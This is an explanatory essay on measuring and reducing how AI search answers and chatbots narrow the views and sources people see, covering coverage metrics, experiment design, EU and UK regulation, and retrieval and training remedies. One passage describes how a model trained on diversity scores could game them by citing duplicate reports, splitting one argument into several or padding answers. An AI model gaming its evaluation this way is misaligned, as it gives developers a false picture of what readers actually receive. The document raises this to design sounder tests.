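Overton pluralism is a more demanding standard than balance, because it requires an answer to present the whole range of reasonable views on a question. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues introduced the term in 2024, after the "Overton window", the range of policies that the public considers acceptable.

To test for it, researchers need a list of the reasonable views and a count of how many each answer contains. For phones in schools, the list might be:

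1. Ban them all day, because they distract pupils.
2. Ban them all day, because pupils use them to bully each other.
3. Ban them only in lessons.
4. Let each school decide.
5. Allow them, so that parents can reach their children.
6. Allow them, and teach pupils to use them sensibly.

An answer that gives only views 1 and 5 is balanced between banning phones and allowing them, but it covers only two of the six views, or 33%. The population's coverage is also 33% if everyone gets those same two views, but it could reach 100% if different answers give different pairs, even though each reader still sees only 33%. A developer should therefore report coverage both per reader and across the population.

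The calculation is the same as Kirsten and colleagues' coverage of valid answers, but the list is harder to draw up. Their framework relies on an outside standard for which answers are valid, and for a policy question that standard may depend on people's values. Someone would have to decide whether to include a parent's belief that phone signals harm children. If a language model drafts the list, it may omit the same views it omits from its answers, which would make the score too high.

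It would be better for a developer to start by asking a varied sample of people for their views and reasons. Specialists could then remove reasons that rest on false claims, and people who hold each remaining view could judge whether the answer states it fairly. Anthropic already has a similar aim for Claude, which it wants to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognize. Even this wouldn't guarantee a wide range of knowledge, because, as Kirsten and colleagues point out, a system can represent every group and still leave out most of what each group knows. For example, an answer about phone bans might quote one teacher, one parent and one pupil but omit all the research.

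More simply, a developer could ask users how biased an answer seems. Andrew Hall and his coauthors did this, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, and found that people judged answers less biased and of higher quality when the model was instructed to be neutral. Hall acknowledges that users' perceptions are an imperfect measure of slant. Like satisfaction ratings, they are an even weaker measure of narrowing. The neutral answers were more likely to contain words such as "balance" and "complex", which can make an answer sound fair without adding another view.

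### Before release

A developer could combine three tests: a fixed set of questions before release, a randomized experiment afterwards, and a panel of users who take part for months. Before release, the developer would ask both the new version and the one it replaces the fixed questions, with web search on and the system prompt that users will get. The set would need contested questions (such as whether to ban phones in schools), factual ones (when a particular ban took effect), and open ones (how to help a teenager sleep better).

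The factual questions are a check on the others. If the new version gives three different dates for a ban that took effect on a single date, the extra variety is an error. Open questions also need sorting. Kirsten and colleagues distinguish questions that have many answers because the user left something out, such as "Recommend me a good book", from complete questions that can still have many answers, such as a request for a proof. When the user has left something out, as in the book request, asking how old the reader is may be more useful than listing ten books.

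Each contested question would need opposed wordings that differ only in slant, such as "Why should schools ban phones?" and "Why shouldn't schools ban phones?", plus a neutral one. With 100 contested questions, three wordings and 20 separate conversations for each, the developer would have 6,000 answers to score for:

- Claims: how many distinct claims and reasonable views a single answer contains, and how many all the answers contain together.
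- Sources: how many different sites the answers cite, and how far the citations fall on a few of them.
- Sensitivity to wording: how much less the answers have in common when the wording is opposed than when it is the same.

Suppose two answers to the same wording share 50% of their claims on average, and two answers to opposed wordings share 20%. The sensitivity to wording is then 30 percentage points. Repeating the conversations separates the effect of slant from ordinary variation. An assistant that always gave the same answer would have a sensitivity of zero, so this score is meaningful only alongside the number of claims across all the answers.

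A model trained to do well on these scores may learn to raise them without giving readers anything new. It could cite ten newspapers that all carry the same news agency report, so the developer should count only the cited pages that add a relevant claim. It could also split one argument into four, so human raters should check a sample of answers. Because a model could also pad its answers by writing more, the developer should compare answers of similar length. The developer should also keep some of the questions out of training.

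### After release

A fixed set of questions can't show what people do with the answers. To measure that, the developer needs a holdout, a randomly chosen group of users who don't get the feature. On a search page, the developer can hide the AI answer from them. A chatbot has no list of links to show instead, so its holdout group would keep the old version, and the experiment would show only whether the new version narrows what people consult more than the old one does.

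For both groups, the company would record how many different sites each person opens, what follow-up questions they ask and what they search for later. The length of the recording period matters. Shi and colleagues recorded the sites people visited in the fifteen minutes before and after a session with ChatGPT or Google. With a similar period, the company would detect someone who reads an answer about phone bans and looks up the research right away, but not someone who looks it up the next day.

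The number of people needed depends on how much they differ from one another and how small a change the developer wants to detect. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that people open an average of 12 different sites a week, with a standard deviation of 10, and the developer wants to detect a change of 5%, or 0.6 sites. The usual formula for the size of each group is:

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / δ²

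Here σ is the standard deviation and δ is the change to detect. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size. The result is:

n = 2 · 7.84 · 100 / 0.36 ≈ 4,356

The developer would therefore need about 4,400 people per group. Detecting a change half as large would take four times as many, or about 17,400. The developer could reduce these numbers by adjusting for how many sites each person opened before the experiment. If the earlier and later counts had a correlation of 0.7, the adjustment would cut the 4,400 by about half, to 2,200 per group.

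Even the larger groups are a tiny share of a company's billion users, but outside researchers have a harder time recruiting enough people. The browser-extension experiment by Agarwal and Sen had fewer than 400 people in each of its two main groups. With the invented numbers above, an experiment of that size could reliably detect only a change of about two sites a week (17%) or more. An experiment too small to measure breadth can still be big enough to measure clicks. Agarwal and Sen had calculated beforehand that they needed only about 125 people per group to detect a change of five percentage points in clicks on searches with an overview.

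The company's records also stop when people leave its product. Suppose people without AI answers open 12 sites a week through Google, while people with them open 11 through Google and two more through Bing. Google's records would show a loss of one site, even though the people with AI answers opened one more in total. This could easily happen, because when Stephanie Wang and colleagues limited people to AI Mode, those people used rival search engines more. Someone may also see a site's name in an answer and type it into the browser, which leaves no record of where the visit began. The developer would need some participants to share their whole browsing history.

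Another problem is spillover between the groups. A pupil in the holdout group may read an AI answer on a classmate's phone, which makes the groups more alike and hides part of the effect. The developer could instead assign whole towns at random, but people in the same town tend to read similar things, so each extra person adds less information. The required sample grows by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1) · ρ

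Here m is the number of participants per town and ρ is the correlation between people in the same town. With 50 participants per town and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is 1.98, and each group would need about 8,600 people. If the company switched off AI answers for everyone in the holdout towns, this design could also detect some community-wide losses, such as the closure of a local newspaper.

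### Over several months

Opinions may change too slowly for an experiment of a few weeks to detect, so the developer could recruit a panel of people who agree to share their browsing and answer the same opinion questions every month. It would measure how much their opinions on each subject vary, and how much any two people overlap in the sites and claims they come across.

This also takes thousands of people. If opinions form a bell curve, the developer needs about (2.8 / 0.05)² ≈ 3,100 people in each group to detect a 5% difference between the two groups' standard deviations. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84 from the earlier formula.

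Panel members will choose how much to use AI, so comparing heavy users with light ones would be misleading. A fairer method is to offer a free subscription to a random half of the panel. Suppose 60% of the people with the offer use the assistant regularly, compared with 40% of the others, and the group with the offer opens an average of 0.3 fewer sites a week. If the offer affects people's reading only by getting them to use the assistant, the whole drop comes from the extra 20%, who must have opened an average of 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5 fewer sites a week. However, an average difference of 0.3 sites between the groups is hard to detect. With the same invented numbers as before, it would take about 17,400 people per group.

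The people who agree to join are not typical either. Shi and colleagues weighted the households in their browsing panel by age and income to match the US population, but such weighting can't correct for differences in curiosity or for the absence of people who don't join because they dislike being watched.

People have reason to be wary of sharing their browsing history, since it can reveal an illness, a religion or a plan to leave a job. A program on the person's own device could count the sites they visit and send the developer only the total. Measuring how much people's reading overlaps is harder because it requires the names of the sites. A common safeguard is to delete any site that only a few people visited, but this removes the sites that make someone's reading unusual. A person who read three national newspapers and nine small blogs might appear to have read only the newspapers. The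 developer could reduce this error by recording how many sites it deleted for each person, but not which ones.

### Who could check the results

Outsiders can run the fixed-question test themselves. Anthropic has published its prompts and grading instructions, so anyone can repeat its political test on another model. Testers should use the consumer product where they can, because the API version may lack the system prompt and search tools that most users get.

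Holdouts depend more on trust, since a company could measure several things and publish the most flattering result. Registering the plan in advance would limit this. Agarwal and Sen registered theirs the day before their experiment was due to start. Their main measures were clicks, time on the search page, scrolling and time on the pages people opened. A developer testing for narrowing should name the number of different sites per person as a main measure. It should also say beforehand which users it will exclude, since that choice could affect the result in a study of breadth. Agarwal and Sen planned to leave out people with an abnormally large number of searches, but they give no cutoff in the public plan.

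In the European Union, researchers may soon be able to ask for some of ChatGPT's data. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms and search engines. This status applies to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million.

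OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. The Commission's announcement mentions assessing and reducing risks to fundamental rights, elections and public security, among others. It doesn't mention data access, but Vermeulen and Lemoine list that and independent audits among the duties. Under Article 40 of the Act, researchers vetted by a national regulator can request data from a designated service to study such risks in the EU. The Commission doesn't name narrowing as a risk, so researchers would have to connect it to one it does name, such as the effect on elections.

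The designation applies to "the part of ChatGPT that retrieves, not the part that talks" (Stan, 2026, *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*). An answer about phone bans that ChatGPT gives from memory may therefore fall outside it. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many of the open questions to be settled only as the Commission begins to supervise the service.

Researchers with access to ordinary usage records would also face the problem of self-selected users, so the results of any holdout OpenAI had already run would be much more useful to them.

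## What broadens answers, and what it costs

If a developer finds that its assistant narrows what people consult, it can change what the answer includes, which pages the system retrieves, how the model writes or where the links appear. Regulators can also change which pages a company may use. Researchers have tested several of these remedies, but they mostly measured clicks, trust or variety of wording, and much less often how many views readers know about afterward.

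### Adding considerations to the answer

The easiest remedy is to instruct the AI to include the main considerations on each side, however the user words the question. A parent who asks why homework is good for six-year-olds would then also read about lost play and family time. Leung and Urminsky's broadened chatbot answers shifted readers' beliefs and did not seem less useful to them. But the broad and narrow answers were both about 250 words long, so each extra perspective left less room to explain the others.

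A system can also mark claims on which good sources disagree. Aral and colleagues propose "contested claim" badges and highlighting that shows the system's confidence, and cite evidence that such signals reduce overreliance without slowing people down. That evidence comes from experiments by Spatharioti and colleagues (2025), who colored the parts of an answer that might be wrong and found that people spotted more of the errors. A badge instead marks a dispute, and the disputed claim may well be right. Readers could mistake the badge for an error notice and ignore the claim instead of looking into the dispute. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found that highlighting a system's confidence lowered people's trust even when the confidence was high.

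A system can also suggest further reading instead of lengthening the answer. In *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*, Budaraju (2026) announced that many of Google's AI answers would end with links to articles on different facets of the topic. In her example, a search about how cities have added green space might lead to a case study of a successful stream restoration in Seoul or a report on the design of New York's High Line. Readers would learn more about urban parks from these links, but both are about admired projects. Someone deciding whether their own city should build a park might learn more from one that failed or drove up rents. Suggested links broaden the range of views only if the system picks some of them because they contradict the answer.

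Suggestions also help only the people who follow them. The models that Kirsten and colleagues tested gave many more names, but only if someone kept asking for alternatives.

### Retrieving pages that differ

Retrieval increases the variety of claims in AI answers, and a system can increase it further by searching with opposed wordings, such as "benefits of homework for young children" and "harms of homework for young children". But more searches don't guarantee more sources. Ray (2026), in *What We Can Learn From Evolving ChatGPT Fan-Out Queries*, reports that ChatGPT limits some of its searches to already trusted sites, and suspects this is to avoid spam. Five searches of the same few trusted sites could turn up less variety than one search of the open web.

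The system then has to choose among the pages it finds. If it simply takes the most relevant ones, it may get several versions of the same article. A standard solution is maximal marginal relevance, which Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein introduced in 1998. It picks documents one at a time, giving each candidate credit for relevance and subtracting a penalty for resembling a document already chosen:

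score(d) = λ · sim(d, q) − (1 − λ) · max sim(d, s)

Here d is the candidate, q is the question and s is any document already chosen. Because the formula takes the maximum, only the chosen document most similar to the candidate counts against it. The developer sets λ between 0 and 1, and at 1 the method ranks by relevance alone.

Imagine that a system has room for two documents about homework and finds three. It takes the most relevant one, a research review, and then scores the other two:

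| Document | Relevance | Similarity to the review | Score if λ = 0.5 | Score if λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research review | 0.90 | Chosen first | – | – |
| News story about the review | 0.85 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.49 |
| Survey of parents about family time | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.42 |

With λ at 0.5, the system adds the survey, which gives the reader a new consideration. With λ at 0.8, it adds the news story, which mostly repeats the review. The system switches from the survey to the news story at a λ of about 0.72.

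The formula doesn't measure reliability. A page claiming that homework stunts children's growth might have a relevance of 0.60 and a similarity to the review of only 0.10. With λ at 0.5, it would score 0.25 and rank above the survey because no serious source resembles it. A developer should therefore remove unreliable pages before looking for variety among the rest.

The method can also discard real disagreement if it measures similarity with embeddings. A new study that repeated the review's methods and found no benefit from homework would use mostly the same words as the review, so the system might reject it as a duplicate. Comparing the pages' claims would avoid this.

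Searching in other languages would add websites. In the audit by Li and colleagues, Google's Chinese and English answers to the same questions cited mostly different sites. Those sites may not add different claims, though, since a Japanese and a British newspaper can both report the same American study. Translation also introduces errors, and most readers can't check a source in a language they don't know.

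### Getting the model to vary its answers

A model can also give more varied answers from the same material. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested asking a model for several answers instead of one, along with its estimate of each answer's probability. A model asked for one joke about coffee tends to give its most typical joke. When asked for several jokes with probabilities, it gives a spread closer to what it learned before its developers trained it on human preferences. The researchers attribute some of the sameness to those preferences, because people who rate answers tend to favor familiar text.

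In creative writing, verbalized sampling made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did, and the researchers found no loss of factual accuracy or safety in their tests. More capable models benefited more. But this is weaker evidence for factual or political questions, where five responses might be five wordings of one view. Readers could also misread the probabilities, which describe how typical an answer is. Someone who saw "10%" beside a well-supported finding about homework might think it was probably false.

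The effect also depends on how the developer uses the extra answers. If it shows all five, each user sees more of them. If it picks one at random for each user, users as a group see more of them, but each user still gets only one, and some unknowingly get a less typical answer. This is harmless when people ask for jokes, but it is a poor way to tell parents about research.

Developers can train variety into the model instead. Standard preference training shows a model pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) changes how the pairs are chosen. The "better" answer is a rare one among the good answers, and the "worse" answer is a common one among the bad. Stories became 74.6% more diverse and the attributes of invented people 45.6% more diverse, at about the same quality as with standard training. On factual questions,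 this method would favor unusual mistakes if the developer's quality score failed to catch falsehoods.

### Links, labels and chosen sources

Better links could broaden what people read without changing the answer. Aral and colleagues want claim-level citations, which link every nontrivial claim to the passage that supports it. They cite a 2025 audit of medical answers in which even a leading system's sources failed to support about 30% of its claims. A link to the exact passage would make such errors easier to catch. But Li and Aral found in an experiment that links and citations increased trust even when they were wrong, so adding them without checking them could leave people worse informed.

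In May 2026, Google began placing more links beside the relevant text, with a preview of the website when a desktop user hovers over one. Budaraju explained that people may hesitate to click when they don't know where a link leads. In October, Google moved links higher in more of its answers (Southern (2026), in *Google Puts Inline Links Higher In More AI Search Responses*). Counting links can overstate the change, however, because some do not lead to outside websites (Southern (2026), in *Google AI Overviews Have More Links, But Not All Reach The Web*). OpenAI has been testing a version of ChatGPT's results that shows only web pages, and a button for seeing more results (Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Testing Web Results, See More & Other Search Results Formats*).

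More prominent links would have to attract far more clicks than citations do now to make up for the clicks that overviews remove. In the experiment by Agarwal and Sen, an overview reduced clicks to websites by 0.23 per search, while citations in overviews received about 8% of all clicks. Even if that 8% is a share of the clicks on every kind of search, it amounts to only about 0.10 clicks per search with an overview. Doubling the clicks on citations would therefore recover less than half of the loss, even if none of the extra clicks were taken from other links.

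Moving the summary lower on the page may do more than moving the links. The lost clicks were concentrated on searches with the overview at the top of the page, and Agarwal and Sen recommend experimenting with designs that still give people a realistic way to reach the original pages. Lower placement might also reduce a slanted summary's influence, as it did on the mock search pages that Xu, Dash and colleagues tested. However, people who only want a quick fact, such as how long to boil an egg, would have to scroll for it.

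Google also lets people choose which websites they want to see more often. *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content* announced that these "Preferred Sources" would carry a label in AI answers. Google says people are twice as likely to click through to a preferred source and have chosen more than 345,000 different ones. Neither figure shows that the feature broadens anyone's reading. People pick sites they already like, so they would probably click on them more often even without a label. The 345,000 figure measures richness, the number of different sources chosen, and would be the same if nearly everyone had picked the same ten newspapers and a few people had picked the rest.

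Letting people choose their sources may even narrow what each person reads. Robertson and colleagues found that people's own choices differed more between Democrats and Republicans than Google's results did, and this feature makes those choices more visible. It has an advantage for the population as a whole, since readers who choose a local paper or a specialist blog may keep it in view when the system would otherwise favor a national site. Adding at least one unfamiliar source to a person's chosen ones would keep some of that advantage and give each reader some variety.

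Aral and colleagues also suggest a "two-click rule", under which readers open at least two primary sources behind an answer before making an important decision about health, money, law or voting. This takes a few minutes and requires no action from Google, but people have to remember to do it.

### Letting publishers withhold their pages

Competition authorities have approached the problem from the publishers' side. The European Commission is investigating Google's use of online content for AI, and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has already imposed rules. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), issued on June 3, requires Google to let publishers keep their pages out of its AI answers and AI training while remaining in ordinary search. Google may not lower the rankings of publishers that opt out. It must also show publishers how often people see and click their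 links in AI features, and take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately.

Most of the rules took effect on December 3, 2026, and Google has until March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages. The requirement covers answers shown to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is based. Many publishers wanted separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode, but the CMA decided that these were unnecessary and would add complexity.

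Google lets sites opt out of its AI features with a switch in Search Console, its tool for site owners. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* says that sites that opt out will get no traffic from those features, but their ranking elsewhere in search will not be affected. Google began testing the switch in Britain and plans to offer it worldwide. Some publishers waited for click data before using it, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out*. Google began supplying that data on December 1. Wilson-Beales points out that publishers can now see how many clicks they are putting at risk, but still not how many they would lose, because some of those readers would come through ordinary results instead.

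An opt-out gives publishers a choice, but it may not bring their readers back. Agarwal and Sen argue that the presence of an AI answer reduces visits whether or not a given publisher takes part. Take a newspaper that would get 61 visits a day from a set of searches without overviews, and apply the experiment's averages to it:

| Situation | Visits per day |
|---|---|
| No overview | 61 |
| Overview that cites the newspaper | 38 |
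| Overview after this newspaper alone opts out | 35 |
| Every newspaper opts out, and Google writes the overview from other pages | 35 |
| Every newspaper opts out, and Google shows no overview | 61 |

The figure of 35 assumes that about 8% of the 38 visits came from the citation and that none of those readers arrive another way. On these numbers, a newspaper gains by leaving only if enough others leave that Google stops showing the overview. If Google can find other pages to use, the newspapers that leave gain nothing and the answer loses their reporting. A newspaper may lose fewer visits by leaving than these numbers suggest. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes a site that opted out and saw a possible increase in clicks on its regular listings, though a single site is weak evidence.

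Zhou and colleagues found that newspapers and other accurate sites were the most likely to block AI crawlers. If the same kinds of publisher use Google's switch, Google will have fewer and less reliable pages to draw on for its answers. The CMA expects withdrawals from training to have little effect on quality, because Google has a large index and can pay for content. That is reasonable for common subjects, but a large index doesn't help when the only newspaper that covered an event, such as a local planning meeting, has withdrawn its pages.

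Control over individual pages will let a newspaper withhold its investigations from AI answers and leave its weather forecasts available. That is better for breadth than losing the whole site. But the pages most worth withholding are those with information nobody else has, and they also add the most to an answer.

Paying publishers could persuade them to stay, but it may favor the largest ones. Google says about 400 publishers are in its News AI licensing pilot, including CNN and the *Financial Times* (Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*). Some new deals with Google reportedly prevent publishers from opting out (Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*).

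Licensing deals might also affect which sites an assistant cites. News pages from publishers with OpenAI licenses averaged 10.2 ChatGPT citations each in June 2026, compared with 6.9 for other publishers' pages (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI-licensed publishers got 48% more ChatGPT citations in June, study finds*). This may only mean that OpenAI signs deals with publishers whose pages ChatGPT would have cited anyway. Publishers with Google or Perplexity licenses had no comparable advantage on those companies' platforms.

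### How much breadth a question deserves

The main objection to all these remedies is that breadth can make an answer worse. If 98 specialists agree and two do not, giving each side a paragraph creates false balance. A broader answer also takes longer to read, and a system that must find variety may have to use worse sources.

False balance is hard to correct by stating how many experts hold each view. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, showed people how many economists agreed and disagreed with various statements. Participants who also read a comment from each side saw less difference between questions on which nearly all the economists agreed and questions that divided them, even though they had the exact numbers. An AI answer that gives each side a paragraph and adds that most experts favor one side may therefore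 still leave readers thinking the experts are split.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) proposed guidance that referred to content that made a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google argued that crediting all of it could mean showing dozens of irrelevant or unreliable sites. The CMA dropped the phrase because it was ambiguous and hard to apply. Under the final rule, Google should take account of source diversity, design and users' experience when it credits sources, but there is no minimum number of sources.

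Reading time is a smaller problem. At 240 words a minute, the average overview on a medical question takes a little over a minute to read. Doubling its length would add about another minute, which matters much less to someone choosing a treatment than to someone with a minor question. The greater risk is that people stop halfway and read only the side that comes first, so a long answer should describe the range of views in its opening sentences.

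The best reply to the objection is that the breadth of an answer should depend on the state of the evidence. "Do antibiotics cure a cold?" is a settled question, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. A good answer says no and cites a reliable source or two. It can still explain that people believe otherwise because most colds clear up on their own, so anyone who takes antibiotics is likely to feel better soon afterwards. It should add that a doctor may prescribe them if a bacterial infection develops. A list of pros and cons would be longer and more varied, but it could lead someone to take a useless drug.

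Whether primary schools should set homework is contested, partly because the evidence is unclear and partly because people want different things from schools. Research generally finds a stronger link between homework and achievement among older pupils than among young children. That link is hard to interpret, since struggling children may spend longer on the same work. Parents also disagree about how much play a small gain in reading is worth, and some children have nobody at home to help them. A good answer would separate what the research shows from what it leaves open and set out several options, such as no homework, reading only or short optional tasks. It would not need to include unsupported claims, such as that homework stunts growth.

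A weakness of this rule is that somebody has to decide whether a question is settled, and experts are sometimes wrong. Until the 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren then showed that a bacterium was a major cause. An assistant that repeated only the accepted view would have hidden their work from people who might have tested it. It could instead have briefly described the new finding and its evidence, and explained that most doctors were not yet convinced. A minority view with new evidence deserves that much space, but a claim that has already failed good tests does not.

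Developers should not rely only on the model that writes the answer to classify a question as open or settled. If the model treats an open question as settled, it will leave out the sources that could correct the error. Developers could instead base the classification on published reviews and surveys of specialists, update it as the evidence changes, and check how often the system presents two sides of a settled question or only one side of a contested one.
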